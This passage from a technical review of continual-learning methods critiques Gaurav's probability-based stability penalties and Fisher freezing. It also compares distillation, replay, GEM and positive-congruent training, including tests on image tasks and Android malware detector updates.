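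In his experiments, Gaurav used a stricter form with a separate threshold for each earlier task. The new loss counts only while every earlier task is within its threshold. Each threshold rises by a fixed amount with every further task, and he searched starting values from 0.025 to 0.10 and increases from zero to 0.10. For example, a threshold that starts at 0.05 and rises three times by 0.025 ends at 0.125. Rising thresholds are wrong for a validated classifier because they permit more drift from the approved version with each update. Setting the increase to zero avoids this.

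The meaning of the threshold c depends on the version of the penalty, so a developer who switches from one version to another has to choose it again. In case III with the absolute penalty, c = 0.05 means an average change of five percentage points in the true label's probability. Case I adds up the changes in all the classes, and case IV discounts them by confidence. The squared penalty measures squared changes, so 0.05 there corresponds to a typical change of about 22 percentage points.

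### Fisher freezing

Gaurav's third method, which he calls EWC-p, freezes the most important weights because a penalty like EWC's always allows small movements, to which weights in the early layers can be sensitive. After the first task, the developer computes the Fisher information, ranks the weights by it and freezes the top p per cent for the rest of the sequence. The remaining weights train with the ordinary EWC penalty. Gaurav tried values of p from 10% to 90%.

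Fisher freezing should help because the bound multiplies each weight's importance by its movement, and freezing sets the movement to zero where the importance is highest. DM-L1 also leaves many weights unmoved, but it selects them differently. Under DM-L1, a weight stays still if the new task's pull on it is weaker than its protection, so an important weight can still move if the pull is strong enough. Fisher freezing selects weights using only the old task, which makes it less adaptable than DM-L1 but more predictable for someone who has to preserve a particular version.

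The ranking has the same faults as the Fisher information, so the frozen set may leave out weights that confident, approved decisions depend on. Gaurav's derivation would support ranking the weights by C_j instead.

Weights that are individually unimportant can also matter together. Suppose one weight has an importance of 0.5, 100 others have an importance of 0.01 each, and all of them move by 0.1. The important weight contributes 0.05 to the bound and the other 100 contribute 0.1 combined, so freezing the important one removes only a third of the total.

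### Why the threshold guarantees nothing

Gaurav calls his bound approximate, and its error can be large because the first-order expansion assumes that the gradient stays the same as the weights move. In a two-class model with one weight, suppose the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 5 the probability is 0.993 and the gradient is only 0.0066. If training moves the weight to −1, the bound gives a change of 6 × 0.0066 = 0.04, which is within a threshold of 0.05. The actual probability falls to 0.27, so the model reverses a decision it used to make with 99% confidence, while the penalty is almost zero.

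Confident decisions are especially prone to this error because the estimate comes from the flat part of the curve, where even a large change in the scores seems harmless.

Within the first-order approximation for small movements, the absolute version gives an upper bound on the average change, but this bound can be far too high. If 100,000 weights each have an importance of 0.001 and each moves by 0.01, the bound is 1. No probability can change by more than that, so the bound excludes nothing, and the real change may be tiny because the contributions cancel. A threshold of 0.05 would have stopped learning long before the bound reached 1, perhaps for no good reason.

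The squared version is not a true bound even for small movements. The square of the first-order change is

(Σ_j g_j Δ_j)²,

with g_j for the gradient, and DM-L2 replaces it with Σ_j g_j² Δ_j². The two differ by the cross-terms, the products that involve two different weights, which EWC's diagonal penalty also leaves out. If the gradient is (1, 1) and the step is (1, 1), the squared change is (1 + 1)² = 4, while the "bound" is 1 + 1 = 2. These numbers are too large for probabilities, but dividing the steps by ten leaves the proportions unchanged. With n equal weights that all move in the same direction, the formula is too low by a factor of n.

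Training moves the weights together to change particular outputs, so there is no reason to expect positive and negative cross-terms to cancel. They would tend to cancel if the weights moved independently of one another, and DM-L2's formula would then be about right on average. Multiplying the sum by the number of weights gives a valid squared bound, but that bound is useless for a network with millions of weights. Wiest's derivation of a similar penalty keeps the cross-terms in a full matrix and gets the squared first-order change exactly. That matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so Wiest's experiments also store only the diagonal unless stated otherwise.

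Averaging over old images also hides damage because, as Wiest notes, a single average can conceal sensitivity that only some inputs have. If stop signs make up 0.5% of the old images, a weight that affects only their probability, at a rate of 1, has an importance of 0.005. A weight that affects every image at a rate of 0.005 has the same importance. If the true label's probability fell from 1 to 0 on every stop sign and stayed the same on all other images, the average change would be 0.005, a tenth of a threshold of 0.05. Separate bounds and thresholds for each dangerous class would address this, but the other errors would remain.

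Even an accurate limit on the average change would allow many new errors. If the old model gave its chosen class a probability of at least 0.95 on every image in a two-class task, reversing a decision requires a change of at least 0.45. An average change of 0.05 could therefore reverse up to 0.05/0.45, or 11%, of the decisions if the change fell entirely on those images, which is 111 out of 1,000 reviewed decisions.

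The threshold therefore helps steer training, but developers cannot cite it in a safety case as a limit on forgetting. Methods that prove such a limit have to control what happens over the whole range of permitted movement, as a later section explains. If the reviewed images are still on file, a simpler improvement is to measure the change in the probabilities directly instead of estimating it from C_j. The developer runs the current model on those images every few steps and switches off the new loss when the measured change exceeds c. In the example above, this would have shown a fall from 0.993 to 0.27. The measurement covers only the images on file, and the final test still needs different ones.

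## Tests of the probability penalties on image tasks

A threshold on estimated forgetting proves nothing about a particular network, but penalties on the predicted probabilities might still reduce forgetting more than EWC does in practice. In 2020, Gaurav compared them with plain training, EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI) on five short sequences of image tasks.

### Five sequences of small tasks

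The classifier was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units and about 118,000 weights. It sorted digit images into ten classes and trained on each task for 20 epochs, or full passes through the data.

| Sequence | Tasks | Classes per task | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| Split MNIST | 5 | 2 | 50% |
| Similar EMNIST | 4 | 3 | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 3 | 33% |
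| Similar CIFAR-100 | 5 | 3 | 33% |

EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters. In the similar EMNIST sequence, the tasks are 2/O/U, Z/8/V, 7/9/W and T/Q/Y, so the first class of every task looks roughly like a 2 or a 7, the second is roundish and the third is open at the top. In the similar CIFAR-100 sequence, every task has an aquatic mammal, a food container and a piece of household furniture, but the specific kinds change from task to task. The ordinary CIFAR-100 sequence takes the first 15 classes in numerical order, three at a time, so the classes that share an output have no particular similarity.

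Gaurav built the two similar sequences because new data in a real product often resembles the old. His example is a classifier that can tell cars from motorbikes and then has to tell trucks from bikes. Earlier work on task similarity treated shuffled versions of the same digits as similar tasks, which is much less practical. The design makes sense only if all tasks share one set of outputs, so these are domain-incremental problems, like recognising the stop sign of unfamiliar design.

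The two CIFAR-100 sequences are easier than they look. The small network, the only part that had to avoid forgetting, received embeddings (the internal representations of a larger pretrained network) instead of pixels. The larger network could already sort photographs into all 100 classes with about 70% accuracy, so it had presumably learned useful features for the later tasks before the sequence began.

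### Average accuracy

The table gives the final average accuracy in per cent over five training runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. EWC-p is EWC with the most important weights frozen. Each DM row shows the best of the four cases, which differ in the probabilities they preserve.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Similar EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | Similar CIFAR-100 |
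|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 55.6 (1.0) | 63.4 (0.4) | 75.4 (1.2) | 37.5 (5.7) | 76.2 (0.5) |
| EWC | 93.9 (0.3) | 70.8 (2.7) | 89.6 (3.0) | 61.7 (2.4) | 83.8 (2.1) |
| SI | 92.6 (0.8) | 78.3 (2.7) | 91.4 (1.2) | 62.1 (1.3) | 83.7 (0.9) |
| EWC-p | 94.5 (0.3) | 72.0 (2.8) | 89.2 (3.0) | 65.4 (3.4) | 85.0 (1.4) |
| DM-L1 | 95.0 (0.3) | 77.2 (2.0) | 88.6 (3.0) | 65.6 (4.9) | 84.3 (1.6) |
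| DM-E0.5 | 95.0 (0.2) | 80.3 (2.1) | 88.9 (1.9) | 65.9 (2.2) | 84.4 (1.0) |
| DM-L2 | 94.3 (0.3) | 71.2 (3.4) | 89.5 (2.6) | 61.2 (2.1) | 83.6 (0.6) |
| DM-L1 with thresholds | 95.1 (0.1) | 80.0 (1.9) | 93.0 (0.8) | 65.8 (4.8) | 83.9 (1.8) |
| DM-E0.5 with thresholds | 95.0 (0.2) | 80.3 (2.1) | 91.6 (1.1) | 65.2 (1.8) | 84.5 (1.0) |
| DM-L2 with thresholds | 94.4 (0.3) | 69.0 (0.9) | 89.4 (2.9) | 61.2 (2.1) | 83.9 (2.0) |

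Any stability bias is much better than none. Plain training does least badly on the two sequences of similar tasks, where a network that has learned the first task can already do fairly well on the others.

The differences between the biases are smaller. On permuted MNIST, the best DM result beats EWC by 1.2 points, several times the standard deviation of either. On CIFAR-100, DM-E0.5 leads SI by 3.8 points, which is also more than the spread between runs, although DM-L1's runs vary by almost five points. On similar EMNIST, DM-L1 with thresholds leads SI by 1.6 points, slightly more than SI's standard deviation. The two-point lead over SI on split MNIST is within the standard deviations, as are the differences on similar CIFAR-100, where all nine methods with a stability bias finish between 83.6% and 85.0%. These gaps could still be real, because the mean of five runs is uncertain by a bit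 less than half the standard deviation of single runs, but five runs are too few to tell.

The average accuracy of DM-L2 without thresholds is always within half a point of EWC's. The main difference between the methods is that the old model's errors have less influence in DM-L2, and this therefore had no visible effect on average accuracy. It may have changed which decisions were preserved, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

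The absolute value in the penalty seems to matter more. DM-L1 beats DM-L2 by six points on split MNIST, and DM-E0.5, which mixes the two penalties, beats DM-L2 by nine points there and by almost five on CIFAR-100. But SI, which also uses a squared penalty, does about as well as DM-L1 on split MNIST, so an absolute penalty isn't the only way to get this result.

Gaurav expected the versions with thresholds to do best everywhere, because a well-chosen limit should give the best balance between old and new learning. Thresholds added 4.4 points to DM-L1 on similar EMNIST and 2.8 on split MNIST, but almost nothing on the other sequences. He suspects he searched too coarsely for thresholds on the photographs. DM-L2 on CIFAR-100 has the same mean and standard deviation with and without thresholds, which suggests that its estimate of forgetting never reached the limit.

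### How many weights to freeze

The table shows the share of frozen weights that gave EWC-p its best result.

| Sequence | Best share of frozen weights |
|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 40% |
| Split MNIST | 40% |
| Similar EMNIST | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% |
| Similar CIFAR-100 | 60% |

Gaurav concludes that realistic images need stronger preservation, and notes that EWC's best λ was also high on the photographs. The pretrained features could also explain the result. If the inputs already separate the classes well, the small network can learn a new three-class task with few free weights, so freezing 80% of them does little harm. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Compared with plain EWC, freezing clearly helped only on permuted MNIST, by 0.6 points. The 3.7-point gain on CIFAR-100 is about the size of the spread between runs.

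### Retention came out about equal

Retention, the share of old predictions that stay the same, is the measure closest to what the thesis set out to protect. Gaurav plotted it only for the first two tasks of similar EMNIST, using DM-L1 with λ between 1 and 100. The four cases responded differently to λ, but at their best λ they all kept about the same share of predictions. He reports the same result for all the datasets, with no clear order among the cases.

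This result is disappointing for a scheme with four kinds of protection for four purposes, but the cases could differ little on these tasks. The first three cases are effectively the same on two-class tasks, such as those of split MNIST, and can differ only slightly more with three classes. The cases also differ mostly in how they treat the old model's errors. If the old network gets 97% of its images right, a penalty that protects every prediction covers nearly the same images as one that protects only the correct predictions. A fairer test would use many classes and an old model with many known errors, like the classifier with 150 errors in 1,000 decisions.

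The retention plot also leaves out EWC and SI, which penalise changes in weights. It therefore can't show whether penalising changes in probability preserves more individual decisions than they do, which is the claim that matters most for a validated classifier.

### A safety argument tested by average accuracy

The thesis rejects average accuracy as the standard for safety-critical systems but uses it both to choose every method's settings and to rank the methods. For example, if one value of λ gave 90% on the old task and 98% on the new one, and a higher value gave 96% and 90%, the averages would be 94% and 93%. The search would pick the first value even though its accuracy on the old task is six points lower, which is the trade the thesis argues against. The published results may reflect such choices, but the table doesn't give the accuracies for individual tasks needed to check.

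For the same reason, the table doesn't show how much forgetting occurred. A final average of 80.3% on split MNIST could mean that the network forgot earlier pairs of digits or that the penalty stopped it from learning later ones. Either way, the best method still got about a fifth of its two-class decisions wrong, which is too many for a system with a safety role. Joint training would have provided a baseline. Gaurav left it out because of the computation required and because others had already studied it, but with five tasks and a network this small, it would have needed little computation.

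The search also covered far more settings for some methods than for others. On the greyscale sequences, Gaurav tried five settings for EWC, 20 for SI, and 100 for each of the four cases of DM with thresholds, or 400 in total. The more settings a method has, the more likely one of them is to score well by luck. If 400 settings were equally good and their scores varied independently by two points, the best score would be about six points too high, compared with about two for the best of five. Repeating the chosen setting on five seeds removes most of this advantage, but some would remain if the seed used for choosing was among the five, which Gaurav doesn't specify. EWC's values of λ were also a factor of ten apart, so the search may have missed the best one.

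This problem affects some results more than others. DM without thresholds used the same values of λ as EWC, with four cases to choose from, and still came out ahead on permuted MNIST, split MNIST and CIFAR-100. On similar EMNIST, however, the versions without thresholds all finished below SI. Only DM-L1 and DM-E0.5 with thresholds, which had the large search, finished above SI, so their lead is the least secure of the apparent gains.

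Gaurav used the same validation images to choose the settings and to report the results, so the scores are probably a little too high for every method. He also didn't test any images from outside the tasks. He gives the example of a system that should preserve its "reject" class, but none of the sequences in his experiments includes one.

He extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, using four simulated driving tasks of increasing difficulty. Plain training solved 1.4 of the four tasks on average, and EWC solved more. Applying EWC's stability update only every eighth epoch helped when λ was above its best value of about 1.

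The most relevant question Gaurav left open is how to define stability, plasticity and retention formally, since he treated all three informally. He also suggested studying the equations that describe training under the absolute and squared penalties, to understand why their solutions differ.

### Little later work on these methods

Gaurav released his code, but searches by title, author and method name turn up no later paper that cites, repeats or extends the DM penalties or Fisher freezing. A 2021 paper that Gaurav co-wrote, listed among the University of Waterloo's publications, is about reinforcement learning for driving. The results above therefore rest on one set of experiments by the person who proposed the methods.

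Other researchers have since run the kind of test that the thesis lacked. *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety* (2024) updates CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with text, to improve its accuracy on one weak class without reducing it on others. The main data are driving photographs labelled by weather and type of scene. The score is the share of five training runs in which accuracy did not fall on any protected class. The researchers chose the settings with the highest share and used accuracy on the weak class only to break ties, as Gaurav's argument calls for. They also kept the test images separate from the validation images.

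By this standard, a penalty with a fixed weight did badly. The researchers compared their method with one that differs only in giving every protected class the same constant weight. On photographs of 365 kinds of places, with 364 classes protected, this simpler method lost accuracy in around 30 of the protected classes even at a weight of 10,000, and it did not improve the target class. Some classes are harder to preserve than others, so one weight can be too low for some and still high enough to block new learning. The DM penalties also use a single λ for everything they protect. In the 2024 method, the weight on a class rises with the accuracy loss measured on stored examples and falls to zero once the class is safe. This resembles Gaurav's thresholds, with a measurement in place of his estimate, but it requires the old images.

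With 4,000 stored images per protected class, all five runs preserved every protected class in each of three driving tests. Accuracy on tunnels rose from 10.6% to 87.2%. Accuracy on fog rose only from 39.5% to 42.8%, a gain about as large as the differences between runs. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The score uses accuracy by class, so a run can pass despite new errors if corrections in the same class offset them.

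*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to protect the approved version of a classifier without a stability penalty. The work was for the US Navy, which wants to track activity on ships' decks automatically. The classifiers keep one set of weights in reserve while another set learns. The new weights replace the reserved ones only if they meet the safety and performance standards and the old ones either fail them or perform worse. A human supervisor must also approve the change, unless the operator has switched that requirement off.

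Goodman and colleagues also tested inputs from outside the training range. A classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees was 100% accurate at 10 to 20 degrees and 22% accurate at 90 to 120 degrees. A separate network that tried to reconstruct each image made larger errors the further the rotation was from its training range, so the system could detect unfamiliar images without labels. Retraining kept the system accurate well beyond its original range when the rotation changed slowly, but made little difference when it changed quickly. These experiments were small too, with only 80 training images for the classifier in the rotation test.

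## Reusing old outputs and old examples

EWC and Gaurav's penalties summarise the old data as one importance value per weight, and estimates based on these values can be very inaccurate. A developer who still has the old model or some of the old examples can instead compare old and new outputs directly during training.

### Matching the old model on new data

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a method by Li and Hoiem, requires the old model but none of its training data. When a new task arrives, the developer runs the old model on the new images and records its outputs. The network then trains to predict the new labels and also to reproduce the recorded outputs. Researchers call this kind of imitation distillation. For one image, the usual distillation loss is

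L_D = −Σ_m q_m log p_m,

where q_m is the old model's probability for class m and p_m is the current network's. In the version that Vahedifar and Zhang use, both networks first divide their class scores by a "temperature" above 1. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and less than 0.01. At a temperature of 2 they give 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, so the less likely classes have more influence on the loss. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* uses half the squared distance between the raw scores instead.

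If the old and new tasks have separate output layers, the two goals apply to different outputs. In the example of the unfamiliar stop sign, they apply to the same ones and can conflict. With distillation strength λ and no temperature, the total loss on one image is lowest at

p = (y + λq)/(1 + λ),

where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Say the old model gives the new sign a probability of 0.1 for "stop" and 0.8 for "no entry". At λ = 1, the best compromise is 0.55 for "stop" and 0.40 for "no entry", which corrects the mistake. At λ = 3, it is 0.33 and 0.60, so the classifier keeps making the error that the update was meant to fix.

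LwF matches the old network's outputs only on new images, so it protects old decisions only to the extent that new images resemble old ones. For example, an old class might have the score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ measure two features of the image. If every new image contains both features in equal amounts, matching the old scores fixes only the sum θ₁ + θ₂. Training can then raise θ₁ by 1 and lower θ₂ by 1 without increasing the distillation loss. But on an old image with one unit of the first feature and none of the second, this change raises the score by 1.

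De Lange and colleagues report that errors on earlier tasks build up as dissimilar tasks follow one another. Vahedifar and Zhang report the same limitation in their own distillation method and note that the targets cannot be recalibrated without stored examples. One partial remedy, encoder-based lifelong learning, trains a small extra network after each task to compress that task's internal features. Later training must keep the compressed features of the new images close to their old values.

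### Storing some of the old examples

Replay addresses the blind spot by keeping some old examples in a buffer and mixing them into later training. The loss becomes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ L_buffer(θ).

If the buffer holds every old example, replay is the same as joint training. If it holds only a few, the network can fit those examples without preserving its behaviour on the rest. Suppose a task has 10,000 new images, the buffer holds 200 old ones and each batch contains equal numbers of both. The network then trains on each stored image 50 times in one pass through the new images. Bhat and colleagues warn that small buffers can lead to this kind of overfitting. A buffer of fixed size also has to cover more classes as tasks are added. With 200 places, it can hold ten images per class for 20 classes but only two per class for 100.

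The choice of examples matters too. Reservoir sampling gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. iCaRL, an early replay method, picks images whose internal features lie close to the average for their class. It combines replay with distillation and assigns a test image to the class with the nearest average.

De Lange and colleagues compared several of these methods on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, split into ten tasks of 20 classes each. They gave the network each test image along with the task it came from. They first chose a buffer of 4,500 images because they estimated that it takes about as much memory as a copy of the network, and then doubled the buffer size.

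| Method | Stored images | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0 | 21.3% | 26.9 points |
| EWC | 0 | 42.4% | 7.5 points |
| Memory aware synapses | 0 | 46.9% | 1.6 points |
| LwF | 0 | 41.9% | 3.1 points |
| LwF with compressed features | 0 | 45.3% | 1.4 points |
| Basic replay | 4,500 | 37.3% | 9.2 points |
| Basic replay | 9,000 | 42.4% | 3.9 points |
| iCaRL | 4,500 | 47.3% | −1.1 points |
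| iCaRL | 9,000 | 48.8% | −1.8 points |
| Joint training | All | 55.7% | n/a |

Basic replay needed 9,000 images to match EWC, which stored none. iCaRL did better, and its forgetting was negative, meaning that accuracy on old tasks rose slightly after the network had learned them. But it was only slightly ahead of memory aware synapses, a weight penalty. Retention also depended on ordinary training choices such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. When De Lange and colleagues added dropout to LwF, its accuracy stayed almost the same but its forgetting rose to 8.7 points.

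### Storing the old outputs as well

A label records only the correct class, whereas the old model's scores also show how it ranked the others and by how much. Dark experience replay (DER) therefore stores each example together with the scores that the network gave it. Later training penalises the squared distance between the current and stored scores. A variant, DER++, uses the labels too:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + a · ½‖f(x) − o‖² + b · L_CE(x, y),

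where x is a stored example, o its stored scores and y its label, and a and b set the strength of the two terms. In the tests by Bhat and colleagues on CIFAR-100, in five class-incremental tasks with 200 stored images, DER++ reached 29.6%, compared with 21.4% for plain replay. With task labels at test time, the difference shrank to about one point.

DER suits a classifier that people have reviewed, because the stored scores can come from the approved version. Every later update then compares the network with that version rather than with the one just before it. But matching scores also preserves the approved version's errors, so the developer may want to leave the examples it misclassified out of the score-matching term and use only their labels.

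### Restricting the training step

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, uses the stored examples to decide which training steps to allow. Let g be the gradient of the new loss and g_k the gradient of the loss on stored examples from task k. A small step down g raises the old loss if the two gradients point against each other, so GEM requires

g · g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k.

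If g breaks any of these conditions, GEM replaces it with the nearest direction that satisfies them all. The conditions still allow the old loss to fall, so later training can improve performance on earlier tasks.

GEM needs a gradient for every earlier task at every step, which becomes expensive. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) uses a single gradient r from a random sample of the whole buffer. If g · r is negative, it steps down

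g′ = g − (g · r / r · r) r

instead. With r = (1, 0) and g = (−1, 2), for example, the product is −1 and the corrected direction is (0, 2). This removes the harmful part of the step and keeps the rest. The averaging can hide damage, though. If a step has a product of −1 with one old task's gradient and +3 with another's, the average is positive and A-GEM allows the step, while GEM would correct it.

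Both methods rely on a first-order approximation and on representative stored examples. On Tiny ImageNet, GEM with 4,500 images reached 45.1%, nine points more than basic replay with the same division of memory between tasks. But when De Lange and colleagues ordered the tasks from easy to hard, GEM scored only 30.7% and basic replay 36.7%. Doubling GEM's buffer lowered accuracy in the original order and raised it in the other two orders. De Lange and colleagues suggest that random selection may have produced a less representative buffer.

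### More weight on decisions that were right

Yan and colleagues, who defined the negative flip rate (NFR), also proposed positive-congruent training (PCT) to reduce it when a newer image classifier replaces an older one. In this line of work, the new model may have a different architecture or some additional training data, but the developer still has the full dataset. *ELODI* extended PCT by distilling from a group of networks instead of one.

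PCT is distillation with extra weight on examples that the old model classified correctly. In the form that Ghiani and colleagues adapted to continual learning, the objective is

L(θ) = Σ_i [ L_CE(x_i, y_i) + λ w_i · ½‖f(x_i) − f_old(x_i)‖² ],

w_i = α + β if the old model was right about x_i, and w_i = α if it was wrong.

At α = 0, the penalty covers only correct decisions, so the network can still fix its errors. Gaurav's case IV has a similar aim but uses estimates of how important each network weight is. At α = 1 and β = 0.5, the values that Ghiani and colleagues chose, the penalty weights correct decisions by 1.5 and errors by 1. Errors therefore get two thirds as much protection as correct decisions, and PCT is close to ordinary distillation.

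The sum runs over the data used for the update. If the developer has stored no old examples, this is only the new data, so PCT, like LwF, does not check how outputs change on old examples. With a buffer of old examples, PCT also compares the outputs on those.

### Tests on Android malware

Ghiani and colleagues tested PCT on Android malware detectors. These detectors need frequent updates because attackers keep changing their programs. Retraining on everything soon becomes impractical, since a service such as VirusTotal receives more than a million files a day. An update can also make a detector miss threats it used to catch.

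Two of their datasets are in chronological order. ELSA contains 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware, and Tesseract contains about 237,000 apps from 2014 to 2018. The researchers divided each dataset into three-month periods, trained on 80% of each period's apps and tested on the rest. An app counted as malware if at least ten antivirus scanners flagged it in ELSA, or at least four in Tesseract, and as harmless if none did. They discarded apps that some scanners flagged, but too few to count as malware. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units, and its inputs were several thousand yes-or-no features of each app. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

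They applied PCT to plain training on each new period, replay, A-GEM, EWC, synaptic intelligence (SI) and LwF. They also combined some of these methods with replay. The buffers held 200 apps. The reference was a cumulative model trained on all the data so far.

In backward mode, they tested each update on every period up to and including the latest. Each cell below gives the score without PCT and then with it. The NFR is for malware only. Recall is the share of malware that the detector finds, precision is the share of flagged apps that are malware, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. All figures are percentages.

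| Base method | ELSA NFR | ELSA recall | ELSA F1 | Tesseract NFR | Tesseract recall | Tesseract F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 1.16 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 0.54 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| Plain training | 3.17 → 1.05 | 84.0 → 83.7 | 84.5 → 86.5 | 2.92 → 1.75 | 84.9 → 81.3 | 88.8 → 88.0 |
| Replay | 2.76 → 1.00 | 83.2 → 81.9 | 84.6 → 85.6 | 2.28 → 1.33 | 85.7 → 81.4 | 89.2 → 87.9 |
| EWC | 3.38 → 1.21 | 83.9 → 83.6 | 84.5 → 86.4 | 2.93 → 1.78 | 84.9 → 81.5 | 88.8 → 88.0 |
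| EWC + replay | 2.56 → 1.11 | 83.6 → 81.3 | 84.5 → 85.2 | 2.41 → 1.32 | 85.4 → 81.4 | 88.9 → 87.8 |
| SI | 3.40 → 1.19 | 83.9 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.2 | 2.92 → 1.75 | 85.0 → 81.2 | 88.9 → 87.9 |
| SI + replay | 2.82 → 1.16 | 82.5 → 81.5 | 84.1 → 85.2 | 2.38 → 1.43 | 85.1 → 81.3 | 88.8 → 87.9 |
| LwF | 1.48 → 1.03 | 84.5 → 82.1 | 85.8 → 85.7 | 1.87 → 1.55 | 84.6 → 79.9 | 89.4 → 87.2 |
| LwF + replay | 1.29 → 1.01 | 83.5 → 80.3 | 85.1 → 84.5 | 1.51 → 1.09 | 84.9 → 80.6 | 89.1 → 87.3 |
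| A-GEM | 3.46 → 1.76 | 83.5 → 82.0 | 84.7 → 84.7 | 2.83 → 2.51 | 85.1 → 78.0 | 89.0 → 84.5 |

PCT lowered the malware NFR in every row. With plain training on ELSA, an average update lost about 32 detections per 1,000 malware samples without the penalty and about 11 with it. PCT also reduced new false alarms, lowering the NFR on harmless apps from 0.48% to 0.13% on ELSA and from 0.27% to 0.08% on Tesseract.

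But recall fell, by 0.3 to 3.2 points on ELSA and 3.4 to 7.0 points on Tesseract. Precision usually improved, which raised F1 in most of the ELSA rows, but F1 fell in every Tesseract row.

EWC and SI without PCT did no better than plain training. Ghiani and colleagues ran both with λ = 0.001, and the scores are so close to those of plain training that the penalties probably had almost no effect. These results are therefore weak evidence about weight penalties in general.

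LwF alone achieved about 80% of PCT's reduction in the malware NFR on ELSA and about 90% on Tesseract, with recall close to that of plain training. Most of PCT's benefit therefore seems to come from distillation rather than from its extra weight on correct decisions. The researchers' own test of α and β supports this. Raising β made little difference once α was high, while raising α reduced negative flips but also lowered F1.

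### Current and future malware

In forward mode, the researchers tested each update on the current period and all later ones.

| Base method | ELSA NFR | ELSA recall | ELSA F1 | Tesseract NFR | Tesseract recall | Tesseract F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 1.46 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 1.04 | 71.1 | 75.8 |
| Plain training | 3.08 → 0.84 | 79.3 → 78.5 | 82.7 → 82.8 | 2.09 → 0.76 | 70.8 → 61.9 | 75.1 → 70.7 |
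| Replay | 2.59 → 0.83 | 78.8 → 76.9 | 82.1 → 82.2 | 1.82 → 0.65 | 69.6 → 64.0 | 73.7 → 71.5 |
| EWC | 3.12 → 0.98 | 79.2 → 78.6 | 82.7 → 82.9 | 2.11 → 0.81 | 70.7 → 62.1 | 74.9 → 70.8 |
| EWC + replay | 2.29 → 0.91 | 78.8 → 76.8 | 82.6 → 81.5 | 1.82 → 0.62 | 74.3 → 66.9 | 76.7 → 74.2 |
| SI | 3.06 → 0.90 | 79.3 → 78.2 | 82.7 → 82.8 | 2.14 → 0.79 | 70.6 → 62.0 | 74.9 → 70.8 |
| SI + replay | 2.52 → 0.90 | 78.1 → 76.6 | 82.3 → 81.6 | 1.98 → 0.58 | 73.7 → 65.4 | 76.8 → 73.6 |
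| LwF | 1.36 → 0.79 | 79.2 → 77.0 | 82.6 → 81.9 | 1.01 → 0.63 | 66.5 → 59.6 | 72.7 → 69.4 |
| LwF + replay | 1.08 → 0.76 | 78.8 → 75.1 | 82.7 → 81.0 | 1.08 → 0.57 | 71.6 → 62.6 | 76.2 → 70.8 |
| A-GEM | 3.03 → 1.33 | 79.3 → 76.3 | 82.3 → 81.4 | 2.36 → 1.01 | 71.2 → 66.0 | 75.0 → 72.7 |

On ELSA, the results are much the same as in backward mode. On Tesseract, PCT lowered recall by 5 to 9 points. With plain training, PCT reduced the number of malware samples detected from 708 to 619 per 1,000. The detector therefore missed 89 more samples, while the number of detections lost at each update fell by only about 13.

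The NFR doesn't count the additional misses, because malware that the detector has never caught can't become a negative flip. Lower recall also leaves fewer detections for an update to lose. Dividing the NFR by recall roughly corrects for this, and gives 3.0% for plain training and 1.2% with PCT. PCT therefore does improve consistency, but a vendor would have to value that highly to accept so many more misses.

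LwF with a 200-app buffer offered a better compromise between recall and flips here. On Tesseract, its recall was 71.6% and its malware NFR 1.08%, about the same as the cumulative model's 71.1% and 1.04%. Adding PCT roughly halved the remaining flips but lowered recall by nine points. Most recall figures on Tesseract have standard deviations of 8 to 12 points over the sequence, so the compromise may have been much better or worse in some periods than the averages suggest.

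### When each update adds malware families

The third dataset, AZ-Class, tests class-incremental learning. The network had to identify 100 malware families, which arrived ten at a time, and Ghiani and colleagues repeated the sequence with five random class orders. Every method had a buffer of 1,000 apps. These are the average scores over the sequence, in per cent, again without and then with PCT:

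| Base method | Accuracy | Forgetting | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 90.8 | 2.7 | 1.52 |
| Replay | 77.7 → 77.0 | 22.7 → 22.4 | 7.74 → 7.19 |
| LwF + replay | 77.0 → 78.6 | 17.0 → 16.1 | 5.21 → 4.89 |
| EWC + replay | 73.1 → 78.0 | 29.4 → 22.3 | 9.68 → 7.51 |
| SI + replay | 72.5 → 78.1 | 30.0 → 22.2 | 9.76 → 7.42 |
| A-GEM | 51.4 → 52.0 | 62.3 → 62.9 | 18.94 → 18.87 |

Here PCT usually improved accuracy, because forgetting was the main source of error and PCT reduced it. Adding EWC or SI to replay had lowered accuracy by about five points, and PCT's large gains with these penalties only brought accuracy back to the level of replay alone. The best combination still had three times the NFR of the cumulative model, and A-GEM barely benefited from PCT.

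PCT needs correct labels to tell which old decisions were right, and the study assumes that the labels are correct. If scanners miss a malicious app that the old detector catches, PCT treats that detection as an error and protects it less. AZ-Class also has no time order, so its sequence doesn't show how malware families emerge in practice.

### Data, storage and privacy

The methods differ in what the developer has to keep between updates:

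| Method | What the developer keeps | Old examples during the update |
|---|---|---|
| EWC and similar penalties | Old weights and their importances | None |
| LwF | The old model | None |
| Replay | A buffer of labelled examples | Yes |
| DER++ | The same buffer, with the old scores | Yes |
| GEM and A-GEM | A buffer of labelled examples | Yes, to compute gradients |
| PCT | The old model | Optional |

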